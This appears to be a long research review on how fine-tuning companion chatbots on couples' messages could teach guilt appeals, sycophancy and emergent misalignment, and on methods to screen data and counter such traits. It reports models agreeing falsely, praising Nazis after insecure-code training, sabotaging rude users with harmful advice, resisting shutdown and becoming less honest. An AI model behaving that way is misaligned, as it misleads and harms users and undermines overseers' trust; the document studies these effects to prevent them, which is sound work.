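The Oxford researchers did not train a model on the original, unrewritten ShareGPT replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three models of about 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They rebuilt the Oxford dataset at about ten times the size, then trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

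Accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, averaged over the three models and the tests of trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge. Shi and colleagues argue that the drop came from a mismatch between the long, casual training conversations and the short factual tests, rather than from warmth.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning small models on such conversations causes much of the damage by itself. It is weaker evidence about the larger models in the Oxford study, where cold training on the same conversations did little harm. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of the misconception and medical tests, which give a model less room to soften an answer.

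The second experiment suggests that warmth still matters. It used a dataset of 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, firm when the user might want false agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Uniform warmth lowered honesty by 9 to 23 points in all three models on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The varied tone lowered honesty by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, and raised it by 20 in Qwen.

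Shi and colleagues can conclude much less about sycophancy. Their three models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before any training, so there was little room for warmth to increase it. Even in its best result, with varied tone, Llama was still sycophantic about 90% of the time.

They also criticise SocioT Warmth, the Oxford measure of warmth. When people chose the more empathetic of two replies, SocioT Warmth agreed with them only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 80% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a good reason to measure empathy another way, but it weakens the Oxford result less, because human raters had separately confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer.

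### What this means for companion models

Suppose a user tells a companion model, "My friends have stopped replying because they all secretly hate me." A model that has learned to comfort people by agreeing with them might confirm this belief, which could make the user lonelier. The main Oxford tests used questions with checkable answers, but the researchers also report early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

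Relationships seem to be a difficult subject even for models that aren't sold as companions. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026, showing that its model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. According to Stanford University (2026), a study in *Science* found that people who received overly agreeable advice on personal matters became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet still preferred the agreeable models. Training models for engagement could therefore reward agreement as well as clinging.

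The Oxford study is only indirect evidence about training on intimate conversations. It used rewritten chatbot replies, not lovers' messages, and did not measure guilt appeals or clinging. Its result might even suggest less clinging, since a model that agrees more readily could also agree when a user wants to end the conversation. The more general finding still applies to companion models. Training for one relational quality can change behaviour that nobody targeted, so a developer who fine-tunes a companion on affectionate couples' messages can't assume it will learn only affection.

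The researchers are unsure whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a real companion model. Intimate, emotional training data might strengthen it, while more elaborate training that rewards accuracy as well as warmth might reduce it.

### Separating warmth from agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement may go together because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, and models learn from what people write. If that's right, the link comes from the training data, and it should be possible to weaken it.

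The link between agreeableness and sycophancy varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, a 2026 study of role-play, compared personas with different levels of agreeableness in 13 models and reported that more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic in nine of them. In GPT-OSS 20B, one of the other four, more agreeable personas were less sycophantic.

Some researchers have tried to separate a model's traits using activation steering, which involves finding a direction in the model's internal numbers that goes with a trait, then pushing the numbers along it while the model replies. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) used this method on three models and could change false agreement, justified agreement and flattery separately. A developer might therefore be able to reduce a companion's false agreement without stopping it from agreeing when the user is right.

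Warmth is harder to isolate. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, warmer and less sycophantic at once:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, standard method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
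| Both, with the two directions separated | 51.5% | 42.0–43.0% |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth, and separating the two directions mathematically recovered only part of it. Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but sycophancy was already at 85%, so there wasn't much room for an increase.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) repeated the Oxford study's rewriting of training conversations on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The warm versions of two models became easier to talk into harmful replies, which did not happen in the Oxford study. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times as high as the Oxford study's, which may explain the difference.

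The researchers then rewrote the users' messages too, making them more sceptical and confrontational, and had the assistant stay warm while calming things down. After training, all four models were warmer than before and less likely to give harmful replies. When the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, most of the safety benefit remained but the gain in warmth largely disappeared. The training data seems to need examples of an assistant being kind to a confrontational user, rather than examples of kindness alone.

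The improvement over ordinary warmth training was not statistically significant for Qwen, and MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. The scoring was also crude, since it mainly checked replies for phrases typical of refusals. Cheung and Yang tested harmful requests rather than false beliefs, so it is still unknown whether such dialogues would also teach a warm model to tell a sad user that they are wrong.

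## How the traits of people in training text pass to a model

The Oxford experiment on warmth changed behaviour that the researchers had not trained for. Training on couples' messages also carries a simpler risk, because some of the messages are guilt appeals and a model may copy them.

### Copying what people do at a goodbye

A language model learns which replies tend to follow a particular message, so a reply's overall frequency in the training text can be very misleading. In an invented example, a collection of couples' chats contains 100,000 replies, of which 2,000 answer a goodbye. Guilt appeals account for 1,000 of the replies, and 600 of those answer a goodbye. Guilt appeals therefore make up only 1% of all replies but 30% of replies to a goodbye.

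Let $q$ be the probability that the model answers a goodbye with a guilt appeal. If we treat each reply as a single choice between a guilt appeal and anything else, the average loss at a goodbye is

$$L(q) = -0.3 \log q - 0.7 \log(1 - q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.3$, where it equals 0.61. A model that predicted the overall rate of 1% would have a loss of 1.39, so training pushes its prediction towards 30%. Real replies contain many words and real models fit their data imperfectly, but training pushes them in the same direction.

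A developer who read 200 random replies from this collection would expect to find about two guilt appeals and might reasonably decide that the data were fine. But saying goodbye to the trained model 200 times could produce about 60 guilt appeals.

How often a companion model answers a goodbye with a guilt appeal may also depend on the user. Suppose a third of the writers in the training text do this at 90% of goodbyes and the rest never do, for an average of 30%. If people with guilt-tripping partners apologise more, a model can learn this pattern and guilt-trip apologetic users far more often than others. The users most exposed would be those who already write like someone used to being guilt-tripped. This follows from how training works, but nobody seems to have measured it in companion models.

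There is evidence of this kind of copying from real conversations, though not intimate ones. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to label 2,000 Reddit threads. Reddit users agreed in 42% of replies to offensive comments and 13% of replies to inoffensive ones, perhaps because people who dislike an offensive comment rarely answer it. DialoGPT, an early chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit threads, was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

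DialoGPT's developers had removed training threads that contained offensive phrases. This reduced profanity, which appeared in only 3% of the model's offensive replies, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. But the model still agreed with offensive comments, which it could do without using rude words. Most guilt appeals don't contain rude words either, so a filter for offensive phrases would miss them too.

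The study didn't compare DialoGPT with a version trained on threads without this pattern, so it can't prove that the Reddit replies caused the model's behaviour. The crowd workers also often disagreed about whether a reply expressed agreement. Even so, conditional imitation would produce this match between the people and the model.

### Emergent misalignment

Copying can't explain why a model's behaviour changes in situations that its training data never covered. Much of the research on such changes began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

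*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the same insecure code appeared as material for a security course, and most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. One explanation is that a pretrained model can already imitate many kinds of people, and training on unexplained sabotage makes it more likely to imitate malicious ones.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that standard tests can miss this misbehaviour. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when the instructions asked for the answer in a code template. GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course version also misbehaved when a prompt resembled its training data. A companion trained partly on couples' quarrels could similarly misbehave when a conversation sounded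 like a couple's, even if it behaved well when asked for a recipe.

### Learning from characters in stories

Emergent misalignment came from training on examples of what the assistant should write. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tested whether an assistant also picks up traits from human characters in stories.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories written by another model, in which one person helps another with an ordinary task, such as planning a trip. In 5,900 stories, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the other 100 (1.7%), the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

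Another language model then played a user who needed advice on new subjects and insulted the assistant partway through. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of these conversations, compared with 0.9% after training on benign stories only. It gave no harmful advice when the user stayed polite. In one example, the assistant gives safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping, then recommends bypassing the breaker after the user is rude.

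Guilt appeals are similarly rare overall but common after a goodbye. In the stories, every insult led to sabotage, so perfect imitation would have produced a rate near 100%. The actual rate was 16%, which suggests that most of the habit was lost between third-person stories and live chat. Less might be lost with couples' messages, because they are already chats.

The result was less clear in a second model, Kimi-K2.6, which sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even without the sabotage stories. It apparently treated the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and gave in, which looks more like sycophancy than revenge. Still, it gave rude users harmful advice more often as the number of sabotage stories increased. For GPT-4.1, a separate test with fixed user messages gave similar results to the main test.

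Traits can also pass to the assistant when a character never puts them into words. In another experiment, the helpers gave good advice about both spreadsheets and emotional problems, and only the narration hinted at which they preferred. One helper's fingers "paused mid-keystroke" at the mention of a spreadsheet task. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind, then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone:

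| Stories used in training | Chose the spreadsheet task |
|---|---|
| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support | 66% |
| No preference suggested | 43% |
| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets and like giving emotional support | 16% |

The preference also carried over to tasks the stories never mentioned. The model trained on stories about spreadsheet lovers chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting films or books 61% of the time, compared with 36% for the neutral version.

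A companion model might therefore learn weariness from weary people even when they say the right things. Text messages have no narrator to describe someone's reluctance, but a string of one-word answers can show it just as well. The experiment measured only which task the model said it would choose, so it doesn't show that the model became worse at comforting people.

### Which characters have the most influence

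The same researchers then tested which characters' habits the assistant adopts. They gave helpful and dismissive characters different harmless quirks. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. After training on equal numbers of both, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the quirks to control for one being easier to learn.

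Politeness alone did not give characters the same influence. When all the characters were polite, the assistant adopted the quirks of those who gave help about 30% of the time and the quirks of those who asked for it about 20% of the time. In a similar experiment with GPT-4.1, characters linked to elite universities through details such as a branded cup had more influence than otherwise identical characters linked to other universities (49.6% compared with 21.7%).

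This should worry companion developers more than the bee example suggests. An assistant that learns most from people who resemble it may learn little from an openly cruel partner, but much from one who is attentive and kind but sulks at bedtime. Removing the worst couples from a dataset would leave many partners of the second kind.

The role that the company gives the model also affects which traits it shows. When the researchers instructed the trained model to be dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive characters' quirk instead. It had learned both quirks and used the one that fitted its role. A model told to act as a devoted boyfriend might likewise draw mainly on the boyfriends in its training data, including their habits, though *Story Imprinting* didn't test romantic roles.

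### Training on first-person reactions

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is more relevant in one respect, because couples' messages are also written in the first person. The researchers started from the idea in cognitive therapy that a person's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and what they attempt. They wanted to know whether a model trained only on the reactions would also acquire the beliefs and their other effects.

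The researchers used six beliefs in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the view of someone who held it. The reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers then trained a separate version of each of ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on each belief's reactions. They gave every version a questionnaire with six possible replies to each item, one for each belief.

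After training, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before on kinds of question the training hadn't covered, such as how someone copes or why an event happened. "Belief" here means only a consistent pattern of responses, and the researchers don't claim that the models experience anything.

During training, the researchers told the model that it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they removed this instruction or told the model that it was a helpful assistant, the shift in its belief was still 44% to 88% as large as with the original instruction.

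Some beliefs also affected how models behaved on unrelated tasks. Models trained to seem incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as their "capable" counterparts on factual questions that both could answer. Models trained to seem worthless were less likely to state a need of their own.

The belief that one is unlovable is the most relevant here because fear of losing people could plausibly cause clinging, but it gave the weakest results. Training on it raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. Its clearest effect on behaviour was that models predicted slightly worse treatment from other people, and this effect was barely larger than that of the other negative beliefs. The study therefore gives little direct support to the idea that training on needy messages produces a clingy companion. However, Wu and colleagues did not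 test long conversations, and attachment may take time to show.

Presenting the reactions as someone else's reduced the shift but did not prevent it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the shift was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

### Training on depressive and suspicious choices

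In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) removed emotional language from the training target. They used a language model to write 1,000 everyday situations for depression and 1,000 for paranoia, each with four possible responses, then trained models to reply with only the number of an unhealthy response. In the depression set, an unhealthy response to a party invitation might be to stay at home because "I'll just bring everyone down anyway".

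They then measured how much probability the models gave to unhealthy answers on standard questionnaires. These are the results for Qwen-2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Trained to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |
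| Negative responses of no particular type | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The models' free text changed too. After "I feel", the healthy version of a Llama model was most likely to continue with "grateful", and the depressive version with "tired".

General negativity produced almost as high a depression score as the depression training did, so the main evidence for a specifically depressive pattern is that the paranoia score stayed low. The training and the depression questionnaire also both asked for a numbered choice, which probably made the habit easier to carry over.

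Paranoia may be more relevant to companion models than depression is. Its training examples included doubting people's loyalty, accusing them and monitoring them, all familiar from jealous relationships. The results suggest that a model trained on a jealous partner's decisions could start to treat neutral events as betrayal. But a language model generated all of Milano and Marocco's data, no clinician checked it, and the researchers say real transcripts are needed to test the findings.

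### What carries over to couples' messages

These experiments used synthetic text in which the writers repeated one trait hundreds of times. Real couples' messages are much less consistent. Someone might sulk one day, send a heart the next and apologise the day after, while writing mostly about everyday things like dinner.

This inconsistency should weaken any general trait the model learns. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the training replies with ones reflecting a different belief, the model's preference for the original belief fell further than when they used neutral replacements. Ben's apologies might similarly weaken the effect of his sulking, but they wouldn't do much to reduce direct imitation. If he answers 30% of goodbyes with a guilt appeal, a model trained on his messages will still tend towards that rate, even if he is kind at other times.

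*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. A couple who guilt-trip each other about money, friends and holidays might therefore influence a model more than a couple who do it just as often but only about bedtime.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that real messages would have such wide effects. The researchers searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features linked to misalignment. These documents featured villains, domination and first-person accounts of abuse. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on lightly cleaned versions of the documents, paired with invented user questions. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned,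 and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. When they instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, the misalignment rate was as high as 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers.

Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data has caused emergent misalignment. Synthetic versions did cause it, but they can't yet say whether this was because of the question-and-answer format or because a model had phrased the text. Couples' chats are conversational but written by humans, so fine-tuning on them might or might not cause emergent misalignment.

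The effect of training also depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models misbehaved more on prompts that the original model represented as closer to the fine-tuning data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the effect. They see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation rather than a switch to an evil persona. On their account, training on couples' chats should affect a companion more than a coding assistant, because the companion's conversations resemble those chats much more closely.

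The meaning of a real message also depends on the couple. *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a study of a tool that helps partners communicate more kindly, treats "I'm not going away, I just want to stick with you" as normal between partners and reserves intervention for messages such as "You are useless". The first message may be lovely from a husband of ten years, but a model can learn to send it to someone who installed the app yesterday and may find it unsettling.

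How people act towards a partner may not be a stable trait. Lee and colleagues found that some participants in the REALTALK chats behaved much the same with both of their partners, while others changed considerably. A model trained on Ben's relationship with Ana may learn how he treats her rather than how he treats everyone.

Direct imitation is therefore a serious risk when a model is trained on real intimate messages, because it follows from the training objective and fits the Reddit evidence. It is much less certain that the model would also develop a generally needy or jealous manner.

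### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on couples' real messages and then measured guilt appeals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 fine-tuning datasets from research on emergent misalignment and related effects. The subjects it names range from medical advice to sport but do not include intimate conversation. Lee and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning on REALTALK chats, but the speakers weren't couples and the researchers didn't measure guilt appeals.

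A decisive experiment would start with couples in which both partners, asked separately, agree to donate chats they wrote before hearing of the study. Trained readers would mark every goodbye and every appeal to guilt. The researchers would then fine-tune copies of one model, using the same settings and number of examples for each. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* requires at least 4,000 examples per dataset so that a weak result is less likely to be due to too little data. The same minimum would be sensible here.

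The cleanest controls would change what the model learns to write and leave the conversations intact. If guilt appeals serve only as context and never as targets, the model doesn't learn to write them, and nobody has to delete any from the chats:

| Version | Training text | Replies excluded as targets | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | – | How often the model guilt-trips already |
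| Friends | Chats between friends | None | The effect of training on informal chat |
| Couples | Couples' chats | None | The full effect |
| No guilt targets | The same couples' chats | All guilt appeals | Whether the guilt appeals are responsible |
| No goodbye targets | The same couples' chats | All replies to goodbyes | Whether guilt-tripping spreads from other situations |
| Rewritten | The same chats, reworded by a language model | None | Whether synthetic text has a stronger effect |

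Each version would need several training runs, because results vary by chance. The researchers should also match reply length across datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that an apparently rapid recovery from emergent misalignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length.

For the main test, the researchers would say goodbye to each version at least 1,000 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did on a smaller scale with commercial apps. They would also test situations that call for the same restraint, such as a user who is going to see friends or refuses to send a photo. They would tell the model that it is a romantic partner in half the tests and an assistant in the other half, to show whether the habit depends on the role.

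People who don't know which version wrote a reply should score it, or at least check a model's scores. They could start with the eight signs of manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which its researchers developed with outside experts. The paper also reports that automated scoring has trouble with borderline cases, and many guilt appeals are borderline. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) has a useful rule for a related behaviour, which counts replies that claim a lasting personal bond with the user or say that the user's happiness affects the assistant's own emotions, but doesn't count ordinary empathy.

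The results could distinguish fairly well between the explanations. If the couples version guilt-trips users who say goodbye and the version without guilt targets doesn't, the model is learning from the guilt appeals. If the version without goodbye targets also guilt-trips users who leave, the habit has spread from other parts of the relationship. If only the rewritten version does it, the synthetic experiments have probably exaggerated the danger of training on real messages.

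None of these versions would go through engagement training at first. Researchers could add it afterwards to the versions with and without guilt targets to see whether it amplifies an existing habit or produces one by itself.

The hardest part would be recruiting couples in controlling relationships. They are unlikely to donate their chats, and a partner who is afraid may not be free to refuse. The sample would probably contain fewer and gentler guilt appeals than the messages a company collects without asking. A finding of no effect would therefore be weak evidence about companions trained on a company's archive.

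## Screening conversations and testing the trained model

A developer who wants a companion model to learn affection and jokes from couples' messages, but not sulking, can check for guilt appeals before, during and after training. In the invented collection from the last section, 1,000 of the 100,000 replies are guilt appeals, and 600 of those answer goodbyes, of which the collection has 2,000.

### Finding the guilt appeals

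A message's meaning depends on the couple, so labellers can't reliably judge it by its wording alone. "Text me when you get home or I won't sleep" is kind when sent to a friend leaving a party, but closer to an order when it comes from a partner who shouted the last time the text came late. Labellers need to see the surrounding messages, and sometimes even those won't be enough. The developer also needs a second label for whether the message would be acceptable from a chatbot.

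People can label emotional conversations fairly consistently. In the study of donated Character.AI and Replika chats, Nguyen and colleagues had three to five people read each conversation and check it for 14 signs of emotional overreliance. The median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Agreement was lowest on compulsive returns to the chatbot (0.53) and distress after a conflict (0.58). The labels describe how users relied on a chatbot, so these scores don't measure how well people would agree about a partner's guilt appeals or jealousy.

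The researchers then tested whether language models could do the labelling. For 12 of the 14 signs, at least one setup met their standard for accuracy. However, they chose the best of many setups using the same conversations they scored them on, which inflates the scores. No setup found any examples of the two rarest signs.

The test sets also contained one positive example for every four negative ones, a much higher share than in real chats. Suppose a detector catches 90% of guilt appeals and wrongly flags 2.5% of other replies. On these test sets, 90% of its flags would be correct. On the developer's whole collection, it would flag 900 guilt appeals and 2,475 harmless replies, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. Among replies to goodbyes, where guilt appeals are common, 94% would be correct. Human readers should therefore start with those replies, although 400 of the 1,000 guilt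 appeals are in other parts of the collection.

Requiring repeated votes to agree can reduce false alarms. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) asked Claude to judge 30 invented conversations five times at each turn. In ten, the user formed a one-sided attachment to the chatbot. In another ten, the chatbot merely flattered the user, and the remaining ten were ordinary. When all five votes had to agree, Claude flagged only the ten conversations with attachment. Under majority voting, it also flagged six of the flattering ones. When one vote was enough, it flagged nine of the flattering ones and three of the ordinary ones. Claude also wrote the conversations, which were tidier than real chats.

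Agreement between models can also look stronger than it is. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) had three models rate chatbot replies as low, medium or high on behaviours such as isolating the user, and the models gave three different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. But random ratings would all differ only 22% of the time, and the 1.6% excludes cases where two models agreed and the third did not. All three models could also agree on a wrong rating.

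### Forecasting with persona vectors

Labels describe the text, but the developer wants to know how training on it will change the model. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this in 2025, in work connected with Anthropic's fellows programme. Their method uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text.

To build a persona vector for guilt-tripping, the developer would ask the model questions likely to bring out the trait, once with instructions to guilt-trip and once with instructions to do the opposite. A second model would discard replies that didn't follow the instructions. The developer would then average the activations over each set of replies at one layer and subtract:

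$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

The vector $v$ points from ordinary replies towards guilt-tripping ones. To estimate the effect of a training example, the developer compares the training reply with the model's own reply to the same message:

$$\Delta = v \cdot \left[\,a(x, y) - a(x, y')\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the message, $y$ is the reply in the training data, $y'$ is what the model would have written before training, and $a$ gives the activations for each. Suppose Ana says goodnight, and Ben's reply, "Fine, I'll sit here on my own then", scores 4.1 along the vector. If the model would have written "Sleep well!", which scores 0.6, the difference is 3.5, and training on the example will probably make the model guilt-trip more. If the model would already have written a sulky reply that scores 3.9, the difference is only 0.2, and training on Ben's reply would change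 the model little.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this score on datasets that mixed good examples with bad ones, such as harmful medical advice. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. The score worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but was less reliable when they didn't, as when training on mathematical mistakes made a model behave maliciously. Training examples with guilt appeals are similar enough to test questions about goodbyes that the method has a good chance of working, but it might miss a more general neediness.

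Their own method, which estimates how each example changes the weights, worked better for such distant effects but took about eight times as long. At the speeds they report, scoring 100,000 replies would take about four hours with the formula above and 32 with the slower method, not counting some preparation that requires a lot of computation.

The most encouraging result comes from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Training a model on all the English ones raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Kowal and colleagues then used a simpler version of the formula, which leaves out the model's own reply, to pick the safest 5% of the data. Training on only that 5% produced the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The experiment shows that the ranking can work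 on human writing, but because malice was very low throughout, it doesn't show how well the ranking would work for a much more common fault.

### Side effects that nobody expects

A persona vector helps only with traits the developer thought of. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model in ways a reader wouldn't foresee. By November 2026 they had 6,575 such datasets covering eight behaviours, each dataset with about 150 questions and answers. Training on any of 1,279 of them made a model act distressed. One of these contained everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet the model trained on it answered criticism with repeated apologies.

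Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose from a list of eight the behaviour each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Guessing did so well because most datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time.

Even 63% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 67% of the datasets made the model resist being shut down. Someone who chose that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. When the only correct answer was the behaviour the search had targeted, the researchers scored 21%, GPT-5.6 scored 57%, and chance was 12.5%. A companion developer would have a harder task, with no list of eight possible behaviours to choose from.

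The search selected surprising datasets, so these figures don't show how often ordinary data has hidden effects. The datasets were also small and synthetic, and some didn't produce the same effect when the researchers trained on them again. But Ye and colleagues cite a real case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a business-skills dataset and found after release that it had made the model less honest.

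### Removing and rewriting examples

The simplest remedy is to delete the flagged replies, or to keep them as context but never use them as training targets. With the detector described above, 60 guilt appeals would remain among about 1,425 replies to goodbyes, so training would push the model towards guilt-tripping after about 4% of goodbyes instead of 30%. This is a large improvement for losing a few thousand replies, most of them harmless.

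Deletion works less well when a trait is spread thinly through the text. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) altered 5% of a model's training data to teach it traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance, then compared four remedies. For broad traits, filtering out the words that showed the trait was less reliable than steering, inoculation prompting or changing the reward. Sulking through one-word answers is also spread thinly across messages, and a reader might flag none of them.

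Rewriting keeps more of the conversation. A language model could change Ben's reply to "Night, sleep well", but if Ana's next message apologises for leaving, her apology no longer has a reason. A companion trained on the edited exchange might learn that people apologise when someone is nice to them. The rewriting model would have to revise Ana's messages too, and the more it revises, the less the data sounds like people talking.

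If the company also uses engagement training, it can change the reward. Bhalla and colleagues describe subtracting a penalty from each reply's score:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $s$ measures how strongly the reply shows the unwanted trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a friendly goodnight has $r = 0.2$ and $s = 0$, while a guilt appeal has $r = 0.9$ and $s = 1$. Any $\lambda$ above 0.7 makes the goodnight score higher. The developer would have to measure the trait accurately, or the model could learn subtler forms of it that go undetected.

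### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting keeps every message in the training data and changes the instructions that accompany it. During training, the developer would add something like "You make people feel guilty for leaving" before Ben's replies, then leave it out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the idea by training a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but answered in English without the instruction. They attribute this to the instruction making the trait less surprising, so that training changes the model's general behaviour less. For example, if an instruction raises the probability of a guilt appeal from 0.01 to 0.25, the loss on that choice falls from 4.6 to 1.4 before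 training changes the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to couples' messages in a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on about 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and abusive. Four of the five training instructions they tried, such as a request for "a very mean and disrespectful response", made the model less abusive than a baseline that only added a safety instruction at the time of use. The model's replies also became slightly more persuasive. People wrote the Reddit replies, so the method doesn't depend on synthetic text.

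The wording matters a great deal. In another experiment, where the trained model agreed with users' wrong sums, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce false agreement. A developer can test candidate instructions on the original model first. Those that bring out the trait most strongly usually work best, though this rule is only moderately reliable.

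The same developer could steer the model during training by adding a multiple of the persona vector to its activations. This already pushes the model towards guilt-tripping, so its weights need to change less to fit Ben's messages. The developer removes the vector after training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with inoculation on malicious replies written entirely in capitals, with the capitals standing for a harmless habit worth keeping. The post *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* tested steering during training on new facts, which tends to make models invent things. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) applied steering to sycophancy in three models.

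| Test | Unwanted trait without the method | With it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation against malice (Grant and colleagues) | 91.9 out of 100 | 31.5 | Use of capitals fell from 99% to 55% |
| Steering against malice (Grant and colleagues) | 91.9 out of 100 | 37.5 | Use of capitals fell from 99% to 51% |
| Steering against invention (*Follow up experiments*) | Above the original model's level | About 20 out of 100, the original level | Accuracy on the new facts was 79% instead of 93% |
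| Steering against sycophancy (Tang and colleagues) | At least 89% | 28%, 60% and 76% | Small changes in how models handled harmful requests, some for the worse |

Stronger settings in Grant and colleagues' experiment removed nearly all the malice but also prevented the model from learning the capitals. A companion model could fail to learn affection in the same way. Ben is often tender and resentful in the same message, so suppressing the resentment strongly enough may also remove much of the tenderness.

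Steering an already strongly malicious model during further training lowered its score by 61 points compared with ordinary training, while inoculation with varied instructions lowered it by less than one point. Steering is therefore more likely than inoculation to help if the original model is already clingy because of the novels in its pretraining data.

### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model has still learned the trait, and some prompts can bring it out. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tested a variant that uses an invented word as the marker, found that bad behaviour returned under prompts resembling those used in training. Even prompts that negated the training instruction often triggered it, although results varied widely between runs. On a companion app, a user who writes a possessive boyfriend into a character description may bring out the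 behaviour the developer tried to contain, and an instruction such as "Never make the user feel guilty for leaving" might have the same effect.

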